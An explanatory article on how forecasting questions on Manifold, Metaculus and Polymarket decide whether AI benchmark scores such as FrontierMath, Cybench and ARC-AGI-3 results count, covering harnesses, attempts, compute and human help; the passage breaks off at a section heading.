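# How AI forecasting questions decide whether a benchmark score counts

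## What are resolution criteria, and what goes into a benchmark score?

In AI forecasting questions, people estimate the probability of some future result of an AI system. A typical example is Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* A copy of the page from 12 July 2025 shows that traders gave this a 58% chance. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, which lets researchers give different systems the same test. FrontierMath is a very hard mathematics benchmark. When the deadline comes, someone has to decide whether the result occurred, using the question's written rules. These rules vary so much that the same score can resolve one question as Yes and another with nearly the same title as No.

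A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that state which outcome settles it and how to establish that outcome. Metaculus, an online platform that scores thousands of forecasters, compares them to a legal contract. By entering a forecast, a person accepts how the platform will later judge it.

### The parts of a forecasting question

On Manifold, a site where users write questions and trade on the answers, the question *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* has the usual parts. The title gives the event, and a background passage describes FrontierMath. The resolution criteria require an average accuracy of 85% or higher from "any fully-automated computer method", and accept blog posts, preprints and papers as credible reports. The fine print allows a system to use any amount of computation. Under the last clarification, if a system reaches 85% before 1 January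 2026, that date is the correct answer.

On Metaculus, the background informs forecasters, but the criteria take precedence where the two conflict. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to make the title match the criteria, to write criteria that leave little room for discretion, and to put the tedious details in the fine print. A forecaster who reads only the title may still predict the wrong thing.

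A question also has an open date, a close date after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolution date, when the author expects the answer to be known. The close and resolution dates can be far apart. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025) opened and closed on 15 March 2025, though the deadline for a model to reach 40% was 15 May. Its 14 forecasters gave the event an 18% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question as No on 16 May.

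The resolver is whoever applies the criteria and declares the outcome. On Manifold, this is usually the person who wrote the question. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and Metaculus has sole discretion over the final decision. The resolver can also be an outsider, as in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which reproduces a survey question and leaves the final judgement to the forecaster Eli Lifland. On Polymarket, a real-money market, holders of a crypto token vote on disputed outcomes. The resolver works from a resolution source, which is the page, body or person whose statement the criteria treat as decisive. For benchmark questions, this is often a public leaderboard.

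A question can resolve to Yes or No, a number, or a date. A platform can also annul a question (N/A on some platforms), which closes it without an outcome, so forecasts go unscored or traders get their stakes back. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered several tests. It resolved to 91 for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.4 for OSWorld Verified, a test of computer use, but Metaculus annulled the part on FrontierMath Tier 4. Metaculus annuls a question only when the facts are clear but the question is not. If the facts themselves remain unclear, it resolves the question as ambiguous, which also leaves forecasts unscored.

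### Markets, scores, surveys and bets

What a forecaster stands to gain or lose from the resolver's decision depends on where the question appears.

On Manifold, users buy and sell shares in outcomes with mana, a play currency they cannot cash out. For a time, the site also ran cash-prize versions of some questions, including the one about 85% before 2028. When Manifold ended the cash versions in February 2025, it settled this one at 78%, almost three years before the deadline, and left the mana version open.

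Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets. Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* explains that a Yes share pays $1 if the outcome is Yes and nothing if it is No, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Mistakes over the rules cost money. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a Kalshi market in which many traders lost money. It uses the example to illustrate how hard it is to write unambiguous criteria that also match the headline question.

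Forecasters on Metaculus submit probabilities instead of trading. The site combines these into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it awards points once the outcome is known. Some of its tournaments also pay prizes. In a worked example on the site, a forecaster who holds 80% through all five days of a question that resolves Yes earns 70 points on one of the platform's scores, and another who holds 20% for four of those days loses 68. If the question had resolved No, the first forecaster would have lost points.

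Surveys collect forecasts once, on a fixed list of questions. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, runs one each year. About half of its 2025 survey concerned benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and the organisers ranked the participants afterwards. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a staff member placed 10th out of 413. In a private bet, two people stake money on terms they write themselves. Unless they name a judge in advance, they have no resolver if they disagree.

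### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is the benchmark operator, which means it maintains the benchmark and runs its official evaluations. Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems unpublished to lower the risk that they end up in models' training data.

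The system submits a short Python function that returns an answer, and software checks whether the answer is correct, without a human judge. Most answers are large integers or complicated exact expressions, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. The system does not have to prove its answer, and a correct answer earns the same point whether or not the system derived it rigorously.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and those in Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Since a large correction in June 2026, the set has had 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Of these 338 problems, 12 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The same page discloses that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, funded the benchmark and has exclusive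 access to part of it. Epoch also uses the FrontierMath name for separate collections of unsolved problems, such as the one described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and a score on those measures something different from a score on the tiers.

### What "Model X scored 40%" leaves open

The first detail missing from a headline like "Model X scored 40% on FrontierMath" is which problems the model was given. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports two FrontierMath scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro: 38% on the private problems of Tiers 1 to 3 and 19% on those of Tier 4.

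The headline also leaves out the scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory, multiple tries or cooperating copies. Tools can matter a good deal. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system in Epoch's collection of runs had solved, while GPT-5 without search solved only one such problem in 32 runs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives web search as the likely reason, because some problems require adapting obscure knowledge. Forecasters sometimes disagree about which tools a question permits. Under Manifold's question on 85% before 2028, a trader wrote that Python seemed to be fine. On Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved No, the key factors listed against a Yes include the claim that the rules forbid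 tools.

The harness is the tester's evaluation software, which presents the tasks, limits what the system may do and records the score. In practice it overlaps with the scaffold, and Epoch often calls its own harness a scaffold. For FrontierMath, Epoch's harness lets the model run Python code, with a limit of 30 seconds per call, and accepts one final answer per problem. Changing the harness can greatly change a score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026).

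A score also depends on how many attempts the system gets. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves with one submitted answer, and pass@k is the share for which at least one of k answers is correct. In two runs on Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems (13%) each time, but not all the same six. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* counts eight problems solved across the two runs, which gives a pass@2 of 17%. The gap widens with more attempts. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5 had a pass@1 of 29% and a pass@32 of 46%, so "GPT-5 scored 40%" would overstate its pass@1 and understate its pass@32.

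Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, rather than during training. Evaluators can limit it by capping tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 with a budget of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with a budget of 1 million. The larger budget may not explain the whole gain, since the model had exceeded the smaller one on only 3% of the problems and scores also vary from run to run. Epoch AI has since adopted the larger budget. Evaluators can also limit money or time. In its evaluations on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch gives a model one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours. In the survey question that Lifland judges, a system may use no more compute than one could buy with the pay of a human who does the same task equally well.

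A high score may also reflect contamination, which means that the system was exposed to the test's problems or solutions before or during the test. Epoch AI warns of contamination in MATH Level 5, an older set of competition problems, because developers have tuned many models on mathematical material that may overlap with it. Keeping problems unpublished reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. For example, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions in the version of Tier 4 that Epoch used in 2025.

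Finally, a score can depend on who ran the test. A self-reported score is one published by the system's developer, such as the 98% on Tier 4 that OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026. Developers and benchmark operators can get different scores without any dishonesty. When OpenAI's early FrontierMath results differed from Epoch AI's, Epoch listed a stronger scaffold, more test-time compute and a different subset of problems (180 against 290) as possible reasons. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Epoch found that most developers' figures agreed closely with its own. Technical failures can also affect an operator's score. Epoch marked three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 answers as wrong because the connection to Google's servers kept failing, and Epoch's *Why benchmarking is hard* names faults at model providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors.

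Some questions compare an AI system with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which eight teams of mathematics students and specialists had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems. The combined score was 35%, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22% on the same problems, so it beat the human baseline only if the baseline is the team average. Epoch thought the average was too low, because no team had a specialist in every field, and the combined score too high, because it gave the humans something like a pass@8.

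### Three criteria for a high FrontierMath score

Actual questions differ on these points and often leave some of them unspecified. Manifold's question on a score of 85% before 2028 accepts any credible report of a score from a fully automated method. The question's author has discretion over validity and rules out obvious cheating, such as training on the test. The clarification that there is no maximum budget for inference (running a trained model) came only in December 2024, after a trader asked.

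Manifold's *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark*, which covered 2025, has stricter criteria. A score counts only if Epoch reported or acknowledged it and the system achieved it on the full benchmark, in a single run and without human assistance.

Polymarket's question *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* counts only scores that appear on Epoch's leaderboard for Tiers 1 to 3. Its rules exclude, for example, a score that Epoch has posted on X but not added to the leaderboard.

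| | Any credible report | Epoch's acknowledgement | Epoch's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | before 2028 | during 2025 | by 30 June 2026 |
| Score | above 85.0% | above 80% | at least 60% or at least 70%, as separate markets |
| Systems | any fully automated computer method | any AI model | OpenAI GPT models |
| Problems | "the FrontierMath benchmark", no tier given | the full benchmark | Tiers 1 to 3 |
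| Attempts | no rule | a single run | no separate rule; Epoch's harness takes one answer per problem |
| Compute | no maximum | no rule | no separate rule; Epoch's harness stops at 1,000,000 tokens |
| Human help | none | none | no separate rule |

The criteria in the table leave some important cases unclear. "A single run" clearly excludes the best of 32 separate runs, but the wording doesn't cover a scaffold that drafts 32 answers inside one run and selects one to submit. Polymarket's criteria are also open to interpretation, because after the leaderboard rule they let the resolver use "a consensus of credible reporting" as well.

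Question authors sometimes fill such gaps in the comments. On Manifold, another user wrote a near copy of the 2028 question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, and told traders that a credible report counts even if the developer used a different scaffold or more test-time compute than Epoch. This user also ruled that only the original FrontierMath counts, even if Epoch adds tiers later. These answers apply only to the copy, so the author of the 2028 question could decide differently.

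Suppose OpenAI announced a score of 87% on all of Tiers 1 to 3 using its own scaffold, and Epoch then measured 78% for the same model on its standard harness and posted that to the leaderboard. Deadlines aside, the first question would resolve Yes if its author found OpenAI's report credible. The second would probably resolve No, though a trader could argue that Epoch had acknowledged the 87% by discussing it. Polymarket would use the 78%, which is enough for a Yes at both the 60% and 70% thresholds.

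## When does a score count as the AI system's own work?

Question writers use phrases such as "fully automated" and "without human assistance" so that a score reflects the AI system's work rather than people's. These phrases clearly rule out help from a mathematician during a test, but it is less clear whether they rule out human help before or after it. They also don't specify which other software the system may use, although software can change a score a great deal.

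### What people can do for a system

Human help can take many forms, as the use of Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician shows. The system runs Google's Gemini models as a team of agents that divide up a research project and review each other's work. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mathematician M. Lackenby used it to answer an open question in group theory. Lackenby chose the question and typed it in. One group of agents wrote a proof, which a reviewer agent rejected because of a gap. Lackenby read the rejected draft, liked its strategy and saw how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof. He then generalised the result, added examples and fixed two minor issues that the system had found in a final review.

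This proof was clearly not fully automated, because Lackenby helped in several ways. The answer is less obvious when a person helps in only one of those ways.

Whether a score counts also depends on the question's wording. Manifold's question on when AI will reach 85% on FrontierMath requires a "fully-automated computer method", which most naturally means that software does everything between the original problem and the final answer. "Autonomous" is weaker, and usually means only that nobody directs the system while it works. Manifold's *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark* requires a run "without human assistance". This can't exclude all assistance, since people built the system, though it sounds like the broadest of the three phrases.

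**Choosing the problem.** On a benchmark, the operator fixes the problems in advance, so none of the three phrases excludes letting a person choose them. The choice matters more when a question asks whether AI will solve some unsolved problem. A mathematician who searches a long list for the one problem within a system's reach has contributed some expert judgement. The phrases probably still permit this, because they describe what happens once the system has a problem. A question writer who wants to rule it out could ask what share of a fixed list the system solves.

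**Translating the problem.** Some systems work only in a formal language, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. If a person translates the problem by hand, as people have done with Olympiad problems, a strict reading of "fully automated" excludes the result. A trader could reply that the automated method starts from the formal statement. That reply is less convincing for "without human assistance", because a skilled translator may put the problem in a form that is easier to solve. It is unclear whether "autonomous" allows hand translation. The issue doesn't arise for FrontierMath, because Epoch AI gives the model the problem as written and names the type of answer it expects.

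**Giving hints.** "Fully automated" and "without human assistance" exclude a hint that helps with a particular problem. "Autonomous" excludes a hint in the middle of a run but perhaps not one that comes with the task. Another user of the AI co-mathematician, G. Bérczi, started by uploading a note with his conjectures, known methods and some directions to try. The agents then produced claimed proofs of two conjectures. Someone could call that work autonomous even though Bérczi gave the agents hints at the start.

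Forecasting questions should allow some kinds of human advice. In its standard FrontierMath prompt, Epoch AI advises the model to start with a high-level plan, summarise its findings periodically and consider a different approach if its answer looks wrong. This seems harmless because every model gets the same advice on every problem.

**Picking the best output.** If a person reads ten answers and submits the best one, the result is neither fully automated nor free of human assistance. It might still pass as autonomous, since nobody directed the system while it wrote the answers. A system that compares its own drafts and submits one fits all three descriptions. Strictly speaking, so does pass@k, because software does the picking. But that software has the answer key, and question writers usually handle this with a rule on attempts.

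**Adjusting the system after seeing the problems.** Engineers can study a system's failures, change its scaffold and run the test again. No person takes part in the second run, but its score depends on what the engineers learned from the first. None of the three phrases settles whether such a score counts, and a ban on training on the test set wouldn't prevent this kind of adjustment. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a mild version from July 2026. OpenAI's staff examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the benchmark's puzzle games, then turned on two general harness settings that the company's products already used. They reported no instructions for particular games. If they had written a separate strategy for each game, the next run would have been just as automated. The best protection is to run the final test on problems the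 engineers haven't seen.

**Repairing the write-up.** On FrontierMath, software marks only the final answer, so polishing the explanation doesn't affect the score. A person who fills a gap in a proof has done part of the mathematics, so the repaired proof is not "fully automated" or produced "without human assistance". "Autonomous" might still describe the original draft, but judges would then have to mark that draft without the repair. None of these phrases settles whether a person may correct typing errors or rearrange the text. Question writers can avoid the problem by requiring judges to mark the system's unaltered output.

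People can also operate a system without helping it. When Epoch's harness ran into timeouts with GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch's staff ran the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The model solved 15 of 48 (31%), according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The staff did none of the mathematics, which is surely what "fully automated" refers to, though a very literal resolver could object that they ran the problems by hand.

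### Guided and unguided runs on Cybench

Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, builds hints into its design, so everyone can see exactly what help a system received. Its 40 tasks come from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which competitors find and exploit a weakness in a program and prove it by producing a secret string, the flag. Many of the tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so *Cybench* (Ho and Liang, 2024) broke each task into subtasks that record partial progress.

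In an unguided run, the system gets the task without the subtasks and must work out how to reach the flag itself. In a guided run, it gets the subtasks one after another, and the last one is to give the flag. In an example from Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), one subtask is to name the type of value that can bypass a one-time password. The answer is a boolean, a value that is either true or false. The wording of this subtask reveals that the password check can be bypassed and that the type of the input matters. In an unguided run, the system would have to discover both facts itself.

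Stanford CRFM calculates three scores from these runs. Unguided performance on a task is 1 if the system finds the flag without subtasks and 0 if it doesn't. Subtask-guided performance is 1 if the system answers the last subtask correctly in a guided run, even if it got earlier ones wrong. Subtask performance is the fraction of subtasks the system answers correctly. In the example, the system answered four of five subtasks, including the last, so it scored 1 for subtask-guided performance and 0.8 for subtask performance.

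These measures can differ widely. Suppose every task has five subtasks, and a system answers the first four each time but never finds a flag. Its subtask performance is 80%, but its unguided and subtask-guided scores are both 0%. Guidance probably also raises the number of flags found on hard tasks, because the subtasks reveal part of the route, though it could steer a system away from another route it would have found. Cybench's official leaderboard has a separate column for each measure, so if a question names the leaderboard but not the column, the resolver has to choose one.

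AI Digest's 2025 survey counted only unguided runs, according to Epoch AI. The final figure was 82%, against a median forecast of 62%. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, which matches the survey question, doesn't mention guidance in its criteria. A careful trader could still have inferred the rule, because the criteria exclude systems with a systematic unfair advantage over the human teams. Those teams had no subtasks to guide them, because Cybench added those later.

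Without guidance, the agents of 2024 solved only tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that the hardest task in the set took the first team almost 25 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 100%, also on the unguided measure, according to the *CyBench* page of LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark scores.

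### Did people help the AI co-mathematician reach 48%?

In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that the AI co-mathematician had scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a record at the time. The system normally asks its user for help when it gets stuck, and Lackenby helped it finish a proof, so a forecaster had good reason to wonder whether people had also taken part in the test.

For the test, Zheng and colleagues built a special mode that accepts no outside input after the initial question. The system skipped its usual opening conversation with the user and worked towards the preset goal of solving the problem. It had up to 48 hours before it had to give a single final answer. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the evaluation, so they couldn't adjust the system in response. The system solved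 23 of the 48 private problems.

People therefore only operated the system, so the score satisfies "fully automated", "autonomous" and "without human assistance" on any sensible reading. This description comes from the developers, but Epoch ran the test, which makes the result more trustworthy than a purely internal one.

It is harder to decide how much of the 48% to credit to the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Google DeepMind built the system on, scored 19% on its own. Zheng and colleagues credit the improvement to parallel lines of investigation, compulsory reviews and better tools. But the AI co-mathematician also had no limit on tokens or model calls, while Epoch's standard harness limits tokens, so the comparison can't show how much each of these contributed. The system probably cost more to run than any that Epoch had tested before. It solved three problems that none of those systems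 had solved, but failed on two that at least one of them had solved.

### Calculators, web search and combined models

Whether a calculator counts as unfair help depends on what the test is meant to measure. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition that forbids calculators, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A short program can sometimes try them all, which tests programming more than mathematical insight. FrontierMath includes problems that call for heavy computation, and the Python tool in Epoch's harness comes with libraries for algebra and number theory. If Metaculus' question on a score above 85% before 2026 had forbidden tools, as stated in one of its listed key factors, none of Epoch's standard scores could have resolved it as Yes.

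Tools can also change how a system approaches a problem. On a question about geometric tilings in an internal Google DeepMind test, the AI co-mathematician turned the core of the problem into a long list of true-or-false conditions and used an existing program to search for a solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder. The AI co-mathematician didn't write the search program, but it worked out how to use it, so it seems reasonable to credit the system with the answer.

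Whether web search disqualifies a score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI considers search valid on FrontierMath, because the problems aren't public and a solver may look up mathematical papers. Search helped the AI co-mathematician in the internal test, where it found the exact statements of theorems in representation theory that other models had only approximated. Search is more of a problem when it can lead to an existing answer. AI Digest's criteria don't allow the system internet access if the people in the human baseline had none.

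An ensemble combines several models and submits one answer. Its score is different from a count of all the problems that any model has ever solved. On Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a trader suggested that all the leading models together, with unlimited retries, could already reach 70%. Another trader replied that 70% was only an upper bound and that the combined figure was 57%. Even the 57% isn't an ensemble's score, because an ensemble has to choose its answers without the answer key and will sometimes choose wrongly. On Tier 4, systems had together solved 17 of 48 problems (35%) after GPT-5.2 Pro's run, two more than GPT-5.2 Pro had solved itself.

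An ensemble that chooses its own answer clearly counts if the question is about "any AI system". The phrase "any AI model" seems to exclude it, but the resolver may not read it that way. For example, Manifold's question on a score above 85% before 2027 uses "any AI model", but its author wrote "an AI system" when ruling that other scaffolds count.

### Should the model or the whole system count?

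Two traders, bens and Bayesian, argued about this in the comments on Manifold's 2025 FrontierMath question. OpenAI had announced a score of 32% for its model o3-mini, using Python and an internal scaffold. Bens said this was more than double what Epoch had measured, and compared it to taking the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with unlimited time, internet access and ten tries, and reporting only the best result. Bayesian agreed that throwing out the nine worst tries would be malpractice but saw no sign that OpenAI had done so. Bayesian argued that a system isn't cheating if it makes dozens of attempts and compares them without seeing the answer, though it does differ from the underlying model.

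The best argument for measuring the model is that people mostly use scores to compare models. If every developer builds its own harness, a higher score may come from a better model, better engineers or a bigger budget, and outsiders can't tell which. A simple, shared harness removes most of that uncertainty. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, gives this reason for keeping its Standard harness minimal and the same for all developers. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the benchmark under those conditions. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

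The best argument for measuring the whole system is that nobody can test a model without a harness, and even a simple harness may take away something the developer trained the model to rely on. OpenAI made this complaint about ARC-AGI-3 and recommended testing models with the settings that its own products use. Bayesian added that if scaffolds made unchanged models far more useful, comparing the bare models would miss most of the improvement.

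For a question about whether AI will reach some score by a date, the case for counting the whole system's score seems stronger the more the question is about what the technology can do. The case is weakest when engineers have built part of the solution into the scaffold, such as a program for solving one known type of puzzle, because the score then partly measures the engineers' work. A question about how much better one model is than another needs the same harness for both. For both kinds of question, the author has to name the permitted harnesses, because the word "model" doesn't specify one.

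### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how efficiently a system plays compared with people. For each level of a game, ARC Prize's human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. Players have to work out the rules as they go, so what a system can remember from one move to the next matters a lot.

When OpenAI's staff looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July 2026, they found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while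 using about a sixth as many output tokens.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on a separate, semi-private set of games and published results from two harnesses on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

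| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's two headline scores, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at the "max" setting, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The harness mattered more than the effort setting, since Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. Extra spending can't explain the gain, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

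Suppose a question resolves Yes if an AI system scores at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026. If the criteria specify the Standard harness, the question resolves No on Astra's results, because the best score is 62.7%. If they specify the Provider Adapter, it resolves Yes, because every Provider Adapter score in the table is at least 85%. If they accept any score on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it also resolves Yes, because the leaderboard includes results from both harnesses.

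A question that asks only for "the official score" is difficult to resolve, especially if its author wrote it before ARC Prize began to report two. A trader holding No could argue that the Standard harness is the one ARC Prize uses to compare developers. A trader holding Yes could answer that ARC Prize ran both tests and stands behind both results. The Yes argument seems stronger, unless the question's background shows that its author wanted a comparison on equal terms. Wording about human help or models doesn't settle the dispute, because the same model played in both harnesses and ARC Prize reports no human help in either.

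A rule against unfair advantages over people, like AI Digest's, would probably allow the Provider Adapter, because human players also remember their earlier thinking. PRO-LONG, a third harness that ARC Prize tried, would be harder to justify because it let Astra write and run code, while ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. In one maze-like game, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

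Scores from different harnesses also cause problems in questions about the gain from one model to the next. News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the harnesses.

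If a question accepts any harness, its resolver would also have to assess scores claimed by outsiders. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. A resolver who can accept any credible report would have to decide whether to believe a vendor's test of its own product, whereas a rule that accepts only ARC Prize's results would leave Opus 5 at 30.16%.

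## How many attempts and how much compute may the system use?

A developer can often raise a model's score without changing the model, by using more computation on each problem. If a question doesn't limit computation, forecasters have to predict how much the developer will use as well as how able the model is. Question writers have tried several kinds of limit. The most ambitious, in the AI Digest survey, ties a system's spending to a human's pay, and the organisers have had to apply it without knowing what some of the systems cost.

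### How extra compute raises a score

The simplest use of extra compute is to let the model reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so a larger budget lets it check a calculation or abandon an approach that isn't working. The gains vary a lot. In Epoch AI's standard harness, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high added only two points on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, which may just be variation between runs. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled between low and maximum effort.

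A developer can also run many attempts at the same problem. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt (p = 0.05), its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts (k = 32) is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. Pass@k can give credit for a single correct attempt because its grader has the answer key.

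Without the answer key, the system has to choose an answer itself. A common method is a majority vote (sometimes written maj@N), where the system submits its most frequent answer. Suppose every attempt at a problem gives either the correct answer or the same wrong one. If p is 0.6, a vote among three attempts is right 65% of the time, while pass@3 is 94%. If p is 0.05, the vote is right only 0.7% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt, while pass@3 is still 14%. Voting works better when the wrong answers are scattered, because two or three matching correct answers may be enough to win. But it can't help a system whose most common answer is wrong, no matter how many attempts the system makes.

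The gap between a vote and pass@k closes if the system can check its own answers. A program that proves theorems in a formal language can run the proof checker on each attempt, throw away the failures and submit a proof that passed. So whether pass@k is fair depends largely on whether someone using the system on a new problem would have the same checker.

Some questions reward consistency instead. Manifold's *What will be the best score (5/5 reliability) on ZeroBench*, about a visual reasoning test, counted only problems that a model got right in all five attempts. A model with an 80% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of solving it all five times, but a chance above 99.9% of solving it at least once (pass@5). The question resolved to the lowest band, 0 to 10.

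Repeated attempts can also come from different systems. ForecastBench compares the forecasting accuracy of AI systems with a mark that expert human forecasters set in 2024, and its operators test several systems every two weeks. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one survey respondent pointed out that some system would eventually beat the mark by chance. If each evaluation had a 2% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one in 50 independent evaluations would be 64%. Limiting each system to one run doesn't prevent this, because a question about "any AI system" resolves on the best run from any of them.

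### Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5

The formula applies to one problem with one value of p. A benchmark mixes problems that a model solves almost every time with others it never solves, so pass@k grows much more slowly than the formula would suggest. The table compares Epoch AI's repeated runs on Tiers 1 to 3 with what the formula would give if GPT-5 had the same 29% chance of solving each problem.

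| Attempts | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent | Same 29% chance on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | no data | over 99.9% |

Some earlier evidence suggested that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N. Each doubling of attempts would then add the same number of points, and the score would reach 100% with enough attempts. Epoch found slower growth. For GPT-5, the first doubling added 5.4 points and the last added 1.5, with each gain about one point smaller than the one before. If the pattern continued, going from 32 attempts to 64 would add half a point, and further attempts would add nothing. Epoch's rough guess is that GPT-5 would level off below 50%.

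As a check, Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. This rules out a large number of unsolved problems that GPT-5 could solve with a few more attempts, but it can't distinguish problems the model can't solve from those it would solve very rarely. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of one correct answer. Because of a software bug, Epoch also ran GPT-5 at medium effort instead of the intended high effort, so the ceiling at high effort could be a few points higher.

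GPT-5 gained 17 points from 32 attempts, and 14 of those points came from the first eight. A question writer who banned 32 graded attempts but allowed eight would therefore lower the score by only three points.

Epoch also suggests using these figures to forecast, since later models may reliably solve any problem that today's models have solved even once. Tier 4 gives some support for this. Epoch AI reported that models had collectively solved 13 of the problems before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, and that GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 11 of those 13 in one run, plus four new ones. But the combined count isn't any one system's score. In a copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* from 9 May 2026, a trader gives scores of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 42% for all models combined, which fall in different bands of that question.

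### Four ways to limit compute

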